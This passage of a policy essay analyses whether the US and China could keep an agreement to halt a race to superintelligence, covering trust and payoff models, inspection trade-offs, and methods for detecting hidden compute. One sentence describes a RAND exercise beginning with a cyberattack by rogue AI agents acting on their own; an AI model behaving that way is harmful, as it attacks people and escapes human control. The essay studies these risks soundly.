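In the model, if the risk is 15 percent, two governments that are each 60 percent sure of the other's restraint will both race. These figures are calculated, and nobody has measured how much trust real governments need.

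The harm from losing affects how much trust a government needs, although it did not affect the threshold. If a government considers defeat as bad as catastrophe, so that the harm is nine times *W*, the trust it needs at a 20 percent risk rises from 44 to 80 percent. Fear of the other side makes a government demand much better assurance before it stops, but it doesn't make cheating attractive.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this situation a trust dilemma. They argue that an AI powerful enough to give a country the decisive military advantage that advocates of racing expect would also threaten that country if it lost control of the AI. Gaining such an advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Racing also risks preventive war, and whoever controlled the AI could overwhelm democratic institutions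 at home.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its restrained rival gets 0. (Their printed table reverses the last two numbers, which contradicts their description of the game.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is at least 11 percent confident that its rival will too. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

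Another example in the same paper is less encouraging. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. It therefore races, even though it is 80 percent confident that China won't. It would need to be more than 90 percent confident to stop. The trust required depends on the payoffs, so nobody can say in general that weak verification is enough.

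### Whether punishment still helps

Katzke and Futerman doubt that governments could realistically make a commitment strong enough to change the payoffs of a state that believes its survival is at stake. Verification doesn't have to change those payoffs, because once it shows each state that the other is holding back, neither wants to race. They think strong enforcement would probably be unnecessary, and that the prospect of war might be enough enforcement.

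Penalties would still be useful in a stag hunt. In the example with a 20 percent risk, if other countries imposed a penalty of 5 on any state that raced, the trust a state needs in its rival before it shows restraint would fall from 44 to 17 percent. A penalty too small to deter a government that wants to win could therefore still persuade one that would race only out of fear to hold back.

Verification can also affect the incentive to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accounts for the chance that the first state to break an agreement will win the resulting race. If its rival detects the breach quickly, that chance may be close to 50 percent. In the essay's model with a 5 percent risk, a state gains 5 by racing while its rival holds back, but gets −4.5 if the rival detects this at once and races too. Quick detection can therefore protect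 an agreement even when the risk of catastrophe is below the threshold.

A state may also doubt that its rival is rational. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) studies two firms that each suspect the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops. When both are highly confident that the other is rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is very small, and it falls roughly with the square of the odds that a firm is crazy. Transparency helps because a firm that is considering stopping knows its rival will see it stop.

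### One racer or two

Competition may lead both sides to neglect safety, contrary to the essay's assumption that a second racer does not make a catastrophe more likely. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives an early formal model of this problem. In the model, competing teams choose how many precautions to take, and precautions slow them down. The three found that hostility between the teams and information about each other's progress could affect the risk of disaster.

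If a second racer adds enough danger, a state may prefer to hold back even when its rival won't. Suppose that in the example with a 20 percent risk, the risk rises to 30 percent if both states race. Each state then gets −27 in a mutual race, slightly worse than the −26 it gets by letting its rival race alone, so each would hold back even without assurance that the other will. The essay acknowledges that something similar could happen if the loser's AI might also cause a catastrophe.

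*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility. Each state can race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to maximize safety, which carries none. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely. Its formulas give three results for a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states with little technological uncertainty.

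- Below a cost of about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

An unequal race is harder to stop. If the leader would have a 73 percent chance of winning when both states follow the same policy, it is willing to join a mutual pause at a cost of about 0.4, but the other state requires about 2.8. When the gap is wider, the leader may pause on its own while the laggard races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to the same danger. Restraining such a laggard would take a reward or a penalty rather than more assurance, because it already believes that the leader is holding back and sees this as its opportunity.

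Information about a rival's capabilities can also make a race more dangerous. In 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager modelled how incomplete information about capabilities affects investment in safety. A state that learns its rival is far behind can be more careful, but one that learns the race is close has more reason to take risks. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect a moratorium to be more stable when states are unsure who is ahead. Ideally, then, an inspection would show whether a state was racing but not how far it had got.

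### What leaders believe

These calculations depend on what the decision-makers believe, and they may not agree with AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Among company leaders, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10 percent or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Sam Altman has said the risk is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called it probably "non-negligible". The essay concludes that cooperation with China should be possible given the chief executives' own views. That is reasonable for Amodei and Musk if they also think a catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good. It is much less certain for Altman and Hassabis.

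Evidence about heads of government is thinner. The essay notes that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, but its author does not know what to make of this. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. They also find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. Taken literally, Trump's declaration in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" treats victory as safe.

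In a 2025 interview, Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) treats his answer as an example of the assurance problem. It may be one, but a politician who only wanted to win the AI race could give the same answer.

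Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They point out that 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, that President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results the same year, and that several governments then founded AI safety institutes. These measures show that officials took AI risks seriously, but not that they would give up a lead over a rival because of them. A government might pay for safety testing even if it put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent.

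China may not even be racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that Beijing is trying to get there first, and none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence in 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment. If the Chinese government really is holding back, better information alone might calm an American government that fears a race, though it might also encourage one that wants to win.

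### When the two sides disagree

Suppose the United States puts the risk at 5 percent and China puts it at 20 percent, with *D* nine times *W* for both. The United States would race even if China held back, so China would race too. The less worried government determines the outcome. China would need assurance, while the United States would need an inducement worth more than 5 to hold back if China did too, so an agreement could require both.

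Two governments can agree about the risk and still race if neither knows that they agree. If both put the risk at 20 percent but each believes the other puts it at 5 percent, each expects the other to race and races as well. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that both countries perceive the risks and benefits in the same way. It concludes that cooperation requires common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows about them, knows that the other knows, and so on. A government might provide evidence of its concern by publishing safety research or limiting its own projects. Statements alone are less convincing, because a government could exaggerate its fears to persuade a rival to slow down.

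Safety research could eventually make an agreement less stable. If a pause allowed researchers to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 5 percent, racing would become attractive again. Roussel and colleagues expect pausing to remain rational only until further safety work is worth less than getting ahead of the rival. The race that followed would be less likely to end in catastrophe, but one country could still end up dominating the other. A treaty would therefore need a plan for after the safety problem was solved, such as sharing the technology.

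### What winning is worth

The model's 10 percent threshold depends on the assumption that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Other ratios give very different results.

| Catastrophe compared with winning | Threshold for cheating | Trust needed if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally large | 50% | No amount is enough |
| 4 times as large | 20% | 100% |
| 9 times as large | 10% | 44% |
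| 99 times as large | 1% | 4% |

The writer Hunter Ash, whose argument the essay answers, thinks the risk would have to be well above 50 percent for mutual restraint to make sense. In this model, only someone who thinks winning would be at least as good as catastrophe would be bad would require a risk that high. Most people would presumably find that view strange if the catastrophe were human extinction, but decision-makers may have unusual reasons to want to win. A commenter on the essay noted that superintelligence might let a leader live almost indefinitely. The author replied that most government officials were not thinking about this, though the heads of AI companies might be. Grace wrote in Time that researchers and investors who seek fame and fortune may also care far more than the public does about which company wins.

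A government may also give less weight to a catastrophe because it lies in the future. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that defeat is an immediate danger while AI with the wrong goals is a later one. Its formula for a country's security takes the country's own AI capability and subtracts a multiple of its rival's, but subtracts nothing for a catastrophe, which makes a prisoner's dilemma hard to avoid. Discounting a catastrophe has a smaller effect than leaving it out. If a government gives a future catastrophe half its full weight, the threshold rises from 10 to about 18 percent.

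### A gradual race

The essay models the race as a single decision, but developers build increasingly capable systems and earn money from each one. Katzke and Futerman think gradual progress would make a decisive advantage less likely, because rivals could see it coming and knowledge would spread between countries. This would reduce the reward for winning. Gradual progress could also make each step seem too small to be dangerous.

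Abraham and colleagues consider a gradual race in which countries choose between normal and accelerated development. Suppose coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, and a country developing at the normal pace has a 25 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. If only one country accelerates, its chance of coming first rises from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth 2. If the countries choose only once, they can cooperate when the shared loss from accelerating is above 2.

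The repeated version of the game adds the returns from ordinary AI products. Suppose each round has a 90 percent chance that nobody reaches artificial general intelligence, and a country accelerating alone earns 0.2 more per round from its products. The shared cost must then be above 3.8 for cooperation to last. If normal development earns 0.2 more instead, perhaps because customers prefer safer products, a cost above 0.2 is enough. Small commercial gains can therefore matter more than a large prize that may be many rounds away.

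In the paper on pacing frontier AI, Fudenberg and Koh model a continuous race between two firms. Each firm can improve its AI at a speed of up to 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed, *g*. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does. When the leading AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this danger in a number, the effective hazard, which they compare with two cutoffs.

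- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms race.
- Between this and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or keep pace with safety.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing everywhere is no longer stable, and keeping pace with safety is.

With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the cutoffs for the effective hazard are 0.5 and 1. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader whose rival always races gets 0.3396 if it slows down temporarily and 0.3448 if it races too. As in a stag hunt, slowing down would be worthwhile if both firms would keep to a safe pace once the rival had caught up.

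Faster safety research helps in this model. If *g* rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that keep pace with safety can then develop almost as fast as firms that race. Research that raises this safe speed could therefore strengthen an agreement, even though research that only makes racing less dangerous could weaken it.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that the effect of secrecy depends on the level of risk. When the risk is above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain restraint however long they keep new systems private. When the risk is moderate, they can sustain it only if they reveal those systems soon enough. Firms that consider AI moderately dangerous therefore need to see each other's progress sooner than firms that consider it extremely dangerous.

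## The case that no agreement would hold

Assurance helps a state only if it would learn of cheating early enough to respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The free world must prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that no state could count on learning in time. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because breakout, in which a state breaks an agreement to gain a decisive lead, would be too easy and too tempting.

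Aschenbrenner does not think that greater concern about AI would help an agreement hold, because a government that fears superintelligence will also see that whoever builds it first could dominate everyone else. He compares its military effect to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. He expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be equally decisive, and thinks a few months might be enough if AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves.

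Aschenbrenner also argues that successful nuclear treaties give little reason to expect an AI agreement to hold. If one state secretly builds 50 warheads, the balance hardly changes when both sides already have 5,000, but the cheat gains enormous power when both have agreed to have none. The arms control of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of weapons, so neither had much to gain from a crash program. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI agreement would be more like a total ban, because a small breach could bring a huge advantage while the technology was changing fast.

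### Building and using

Hunter Ash (2026) argues that nuclear deterrence is the wrong model for AI. A state can build nuclear weapons and leave them unused, ready to retaliate if anyone attacks. With superintelligence, Ash writes, "making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A state that refrains from building it therefore has nothing to retaliate with. If a rival secretly builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the race is over before the other state can start.

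Ash's claim is too strong if taken literally. A developer can train a system and keep it isolated, and companies already keep new systems private for a time. But the developer might put a finished system to use within days, so a rival could not safely wait and would have to respond while the system was still in development.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that deciding to build superintelligence resembles deciding to launch nuclear weapons. In its example, both states get 0 if neither launches, and a state that launches first gets −2 because the other retaliates. A state that expects an attack anyway gets −4 by launching and −5 by waiting. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt. With AI, the danger of losing control of the system takes the place of retaliation. The comparison is useful, but nuclear retaliation is nearly certain, while a confident government may convince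 itself that it can keep control of its AI.

### Racing for a margin of safety

If an agreement would fail, a state has to choose between racing and letting its rival win. Aschenbrenner argues that racing is then also the safer course, provided the United States and its allies get well ahead. A two-year lead would let them stop for six months at a dangerous point or move much of their compute to safety research, but a two-month lead would leave them no time to spare.

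This is a serious argument, and it does not assume that AI is safe, since Aschenbrenner expects extreme risks during rapid progress. But the argument requires a lead that the United States may not have. Scher and colleagues estimated a gap of only about six months in 2025. Aschenbrenner also warned that China could steal American methods, and thought someone could explain the essential ones in an hour-long call. If the lead is short and hard to protect, more racing may produce the close contest that he considers most dangerous.

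Experts also disagree about the effects of a faster AI race. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable, because states would spend less time guessing at each other's capabilities. Miles Brundage answers that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Even if Kreps is right about miscalculation between governments, a faster race would leave less time to learn how to control the systems.

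### Promises about future power

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have used commitment problems to explain why two states fight or arm when a peaceful bargain would suit both better. A state that expects to become much stronger can promise to treat its rival well, but it may have no reason to keep the promise once it has the power.

Suppose states A and B equally share benefits worth 100 a year, and A expects B to have superintelligence next year. If A fights now, perhaps by sabotaging B's project, the conflict destroys 20 a year and leaves each with 40, so A gets 400 over ten years. If A waits, B will be strong enough from next year to leave it with only 10 a year. Even if B gave A the whole 100 in the first year to keep it from fighting, A would get only 190 over the ten years. A therefore fights, even though each state would have received 500 by keeping the equal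 split.

The two could reach a bargain if the shift in power were smaller. If A could still secure 35 per year once B became stronger, waiting could bring A as much as 415.

The problem also affects Aschenbrenner's own plan. He would have the United States, once it was clearly going to win, offer China a share of the benefits and a guarantee of noninterference. China would have to accept that guarantee from a state that no longer needed anything from it. China might prefer to attack while it still could, and Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives for first strikes. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might enable countries to make binding commitments, but China would need one before the United States had won.

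A mutual halt avoids the problem by preventing the shift in power. Each state then has to trust only that the other has stopped, which inspectors can check.

### Why inspection can defeat an agreement

*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it, and that these opposed aims make meaningful arms control impossible. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that hostile aims alone don't rule out an agreement. Arming is expensive, so even enemies would gain by agreeing to the balance of power that an arms race would produce and saving the money. They wouldn't have to trust each other, since a state can prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors.

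The difficulty, they argue, is that inspectors see more than compliance. A visit to a military base can show that it holds no banned weapons, but also how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman model a state A that monitors and a state B that might arm. A workable agreement has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** A must be likely enough to catch B that arming in secret doesn't pay.
- **Security:** A must not learn so much that it would rather attack B, or build up its own forces against B, than keep the agreement.

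Leaving out the small effect of discounting from one period to the next, secret arming doesn't pay if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

where *λ* is the chance that B's effort succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and *S* is the most that A can offer B for complying. *G* is B's gain from succeeding, compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is what the effort costs. B loses the reward if A detects the effort and also if it succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known.

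Suppose states A and B have 100 to divide, and a conflict would destroy 10 of it. A new weapon would guarantee B 80. Trying to develop it would use up 2 and have a 20 percent chance of success. B could also expel the inspectors and arm openly, which would give it 46 on average. The agreement must therefore give B at least 46, and give A at least what it could get in a conflict by exploiting its inspectors' knowledge. If these two amounts add up to more than 100, no division satisfies both states.

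| Monitoring | Chance of detection | A and B's payoffs in a conflict | B's gain from secret arming | B's expected loss | Minimum needed to satisfy both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies | 30% | 50, 40 | 6 | 4.4 | 96 | B cheats |
| Limited inspections | 60% | 52, 38 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 98 | The agreement holds |
| Inspections anywhere, at any time | 95% | 60, 30 | 8 | 9.6 | 106 | The agreement fails |

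In this example, limited inspections work. But if the inspections exposed B enough to raise A's payoff in a conflict to 56, the minimum would be 102, and none of the three arrangements would work.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspection revealed nothing that would be useful in a conflict, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a country would see its rival's breakout as soon as it began and could respond as quickly as it would have without an agreement. Aschenbrenner's claim that breakout is easy therefore rules out a treaty only if monitoring is also too weak or too dangerous. However, a country that had closed its AI laboratories might respond more slowly than one that had kept racing, so an AI agreement might have to let both sides keep the ability to restart.

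### Iraq

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its programs for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect himself. The United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors had good reason to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. Inspectors also needed access to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programs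 and handled his personal safety. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved such sites, and on captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime.

Inspectors could have established whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, as an American-led team did at modest cost by searching the country after the invasion. But any inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States before the invasion would have endangered Saddam.

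Iraq's case is good evidence that an innocent state may refuse inspection, but it does not establish why. Iraq also had reason to suspect that the United States would keep sanctions in place whatever the inspectors found, which would have made cooperation pointless even if it were safe. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between inspection and security in arms negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War, though states sometimes found a way around it.

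### Inspecting a data center

Data centers are safer to inspect than sensitive government sites such as palaces. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to involve milder trade-offs when an activity needs a few large facilities that are hard to disguise, and when private companies with no security role run them. They contrast plants that produce nuclear material with the work of turning that material into a bomb, which could happen at many military bases. Frontier training is more like producing nuclear material, as long as it needs enormous data centers.

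The same chips can train a prohibited model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors may need to know what the computers are doing. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a general dilemma: states want to limit the military use of such technology without losing its civilian benefits. In their chapter for the 2025 collection, they place AI in an arms control "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are so alike and so closely connected that verification would expose both military and economic secrets.

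Some of the secrets that inspectors could learn at an AI site could decide the AI race. An inspector who copied a model or learned how a company trained it could give a rival the lead that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Inspectors might also learn how to disable the site. A government that relies on sabotage for enforcement would find that knowledge more useful, so the threat of sabotage could make its rival less willing to accept inspections.

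The danger from inspections is probably smaller than it was for Iraq in one important respect, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which limit what either could do with knowledge of the other's weaknesses. American companies may have more valuable methods to lose, while the Chinese government, which is generally more secretive, may worry about everything else an inspector sees.

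Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. Both governments would have to trust it to report violations and keep out spies, and the infiltration in Iraq shows why they might not. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware. That could make military systems easier to limit, but it would do little about a company building superintelligence for civilian customers.

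### What the sceptics assume

In the stag hunt model of the race, restraint can make sense at a risk of catastrophe far below Ash's 50 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that winning the race is too dangerous to be attractive. In their final example, mutual restraint gives each side a payoff of 5, while a side that races alone gets 3. This answers Ash but is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who accepts that the risks are high and expects governments to fear defeat more.

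Both sceptics also assume that the winner takes all. In the 2025 collection, Fearon doubts that AI would let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or build a perfect defense against them. The attacker could not test such a complex operation in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Even a state with an overwhelming economic and conventional advantage could not safely invade a nuclear power. If Fearon is right, the weaker state in the earlier example may secure 35 a year rather than 10, and the commitment problem becomes manageable.

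Governments would have to believe this, though. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do, even if they are wrong. A government that thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might attack, even if the rival had no such capability.

Aschenbrenner adds that climate treaties have done badly on a problem that seems far easier than AI coordination. But an AI agreement could begin with two countries, whereas climate policy needs many to act. Looking more broadly at past agreements, War on the Rocks also reports that arms control is possible even when relations are tense.

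The sceptics' remaining assumption is that a state could hide a decisive project. Ash considers a treaty nearly impossible to enforce but leaves the argument for another post. Aschenbrenner gives reasons a state would want to start a secret crash program but says much less about how it would hide one.

### Simulated races

No two governments have tried to keep an agreement to halt frontier AI, so some researchers have used role-play. In Intelligence Rising, players represent the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu as they compete to build radically transformative AI. Its facilitators ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. International agreements came up repeatedly, and so did the difficulty of making them robust.

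These games show that people playing rivals can find reasons to negotiate, but not how often real governments would do so. Players have no voters or armies to answer to, and they know the exercise is about the dangers of an AI race. The designers also influence the result by deciding how dangerous the technology is and how easily a player can conceal a project.

More recent exercises have mostly examined how officials might handle a crisis. Rich Girven of the research organization RAND describes 52 two-hour sessions based on nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has now run hundreds of simulations. In the "Two Moonshots" scenario of RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants had to judge whether technical claims about a large Chinese AI program were true. Another scenario in the series, "Robot Insurgency," began with a global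 cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own.

Neither scenario tests whether a treaty would last, but both suggest a practical weakness in any plan that relies on punishment, because officials may not agree on what happened in time to respond. The think tank CNAS (2026) has recommended a further exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop Chinese AI development. It also wants diplomatic channels with China, and rejects both unmanaged competition and "unrealistic cooperation".

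### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about the response window, the time a complying state has to detect a breakout and respond effectively. If a secret project needs a year of visible construction and another year to produce a decisive advantage, reciprocity and sabotage are both plausible responses, but if it needs only a few weeks on computers that already serve ordinary customers, Aschenbrenner's argument is much stronger. Inspectors must also be able to find the project without exposing the state they are inspecting.

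The positions also differ on whether threats and rewards can influence great powers. Supporters of clubs expect access to trade and technology to matter, and supporters of coercion expect governments to fear sabotage. The sceptics think the gains from winning the race are too large for either to work. The case for assurance depends less on threats and rewards, but only if both governments believe that winning would be dangerous.

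Finally, an agreement between governments is worth little unless each can and will make its own companies comply. If a company secretly broke the limits, a rival government would face the same danger whether the company's own government had kept its promise or had encouraged the breach and denied it.

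## Can a secret advance be caught in time?

Governments may refuse to sign an agreement if they doubt they could catch a secret advance in time. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can verify them.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) give inspectors three tasks: checking that chips in monitored data centers are used within the rules, that newly made chips go into such data centers, and that nobody has hidden chips elsewhere. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls.

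### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest to follow. So few factories make them that inspectors could track each chip from production to a monitored data center, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory for frontier AI chips would currently be too large and complex to build. If tracking worked, inspectors would only have to search for chips hidden before the agreement began.

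Nobody has a full account of the chips that already exist. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It traced only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total, to the data centers that hold them. Governments could probably do much better, because Epoch AI relied on public sources, looked only for large sites and could not demand sales records. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

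### Finding hidden data centers

Satellites can spot a large data center by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable for sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A cheat could therefore split a project among smaller sites. Developers normally train a model in one place because the machines must exchange updates constantly, but newer methods let separate sites exchange updates only occasionally.

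Small sites still use a lot of electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes and too much to hide in a house. A training run would also look odd in most businesses because it draws power around the clock, while they use far less at night. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six used power that steadily. Utilities already find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, and BC Hydro in Canada used meters on its power lines to cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by over 80 percent.

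A cheat could instead put the chips inside a factory that already uses a great deal of power. Inspectors would have to visit possible hosts, and Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need about 30,000 inspections a year, roughly as many as its workplace safety agency carries out. A larger secret site would have fewer places to hide. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations in two years at a single site would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to conceal that load.

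Parshall's estimates cover the American grid, so the United States could check China this way only if China shared similar data. The estimates also leave out sites that generate their own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and that reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a government might be able to power a large secret site without using the grid.

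A state could even build a data center under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site with the power of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible but very demanding. Other states would be most likely to notice it during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. A finished site would be much harder to find.

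People may reveal what satellites and meters do not detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, interviews and whistleblowers as highly feasible and usable within a year. However, a smaller project has fewer employees who might disclose it.

### Checking what chips are doing

An inspector can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out. Inspectors therefore have to watch the chips while they run or have a record that the owner cannot change.

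One method is to limit how fast machines can exchange data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compared two machines training a model with the same machines answering requests. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the machines, roughly 100,000 times as much as answering requests. The researchers found that a limit of 1 megabyte a second would let the machines answer requests but keep a training run from finishing in a reasonable time. They then tried to evade the limit by having each machine train alone for 500 steps before sharing its results. This cut the traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take more than a day to send at the permitted speed.

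The experiment used only four chips, and the monitoring software ran on the developer's own machines. In a real agreement, inspectors would have to check that the developer had not altered the software or added a hidden cable. Better methods of training on separate machines could also make the limit less effective.

Another approach is to attach devices called network taps to the cables connecting a data center to the outside world. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that these would add less than 0.01 percent to the upfront cost of a data center, though monitoring the much heavier traffic inside it would be harder. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that the taps record a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. An auditor could later ask for the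 original data, confirm that it matches the fingerprint, and have a secure facility check it without revealing trade secrets.

The most ambitious proposal is to build monitoring into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a secure processor, attached to each AI chip, that could prove the chip had followed agreed rules or block a computation that would break them. Neither the United States nor China would trust a processor designed by the other alone, so each could supply one, and the device would lock if the two disagreed.

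Inspectors would also have to test finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand and 1,000 devices were compromised, they would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one compromised device. Chips already in use would lack these processors, so governments would have to monitor them in some other way or retire them.

| Method | What it can reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Data centers above about 10 megawatts | In use |
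| Spies, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects that someone is willing or careless enough to reveal | Usable within a year |
| Power records | Large, steady loads | Utilities find other hidden loads this way |
| Chip tracking | Where new chips go | Feasible, but needs cooperation from chipmaking countries |
| Limits on network traffic | Whether linked machines could be training a model | Small prototypes |
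| Network taps | What data enters and leaves | Early prototypes |
| Secure processors on AI chips | Whether each chip followed the rules | Proposed |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends combining methods, since none is foolproof. If three independent methods each had a 30 percent chance of catching a breakout, at least one would catch it 66 percent of the time. The real figure could be lower, because a state that hid a site from satellites would probably hide its power supply too.

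### Better algorithms

All the methods based on compute become weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need only 10,000 in about two years, and satellites might miss it. Restrictions on research would slow this decline. Parshall cites an assumption that efficiency would still improve by 50 percent a year under a treaty like MIRI's, in which case the same tenfold drop would take nearly six years.

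The search for secret sites may eventually become hopeless. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as the site needed for an advance shrinks, it becomes harder to distinguish from an ordinary building, and there are many more buildings to check. Tracking new chips and watching known data centers would still help, but more people would own enough hardware to break the agreement.

### How much monitoring is enough

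Nuclear inspectors can calculate how long a state would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and schedule their visits accordingly. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that there is no comparable science for predicting AI progress. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) instead uses a hypothetical case to examine how much monitoring an agreement would need and how long it could last.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that could pause frontier development while continuing safety research. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, each pays for the monitoring and then chooses whether to keep the pause or secretly advance. If monitors discover a breakout in time, the other country can resume development. The model uses these symbols:

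- *C* is a country's payoff if both keep the pause, before it pays for monitoring.
- *T* is its payoff from a breakout that the other country does not answer in time.
- *R* is its payoff if both race.
- *S* is its payoff if it keeps waiting while the other country advances.
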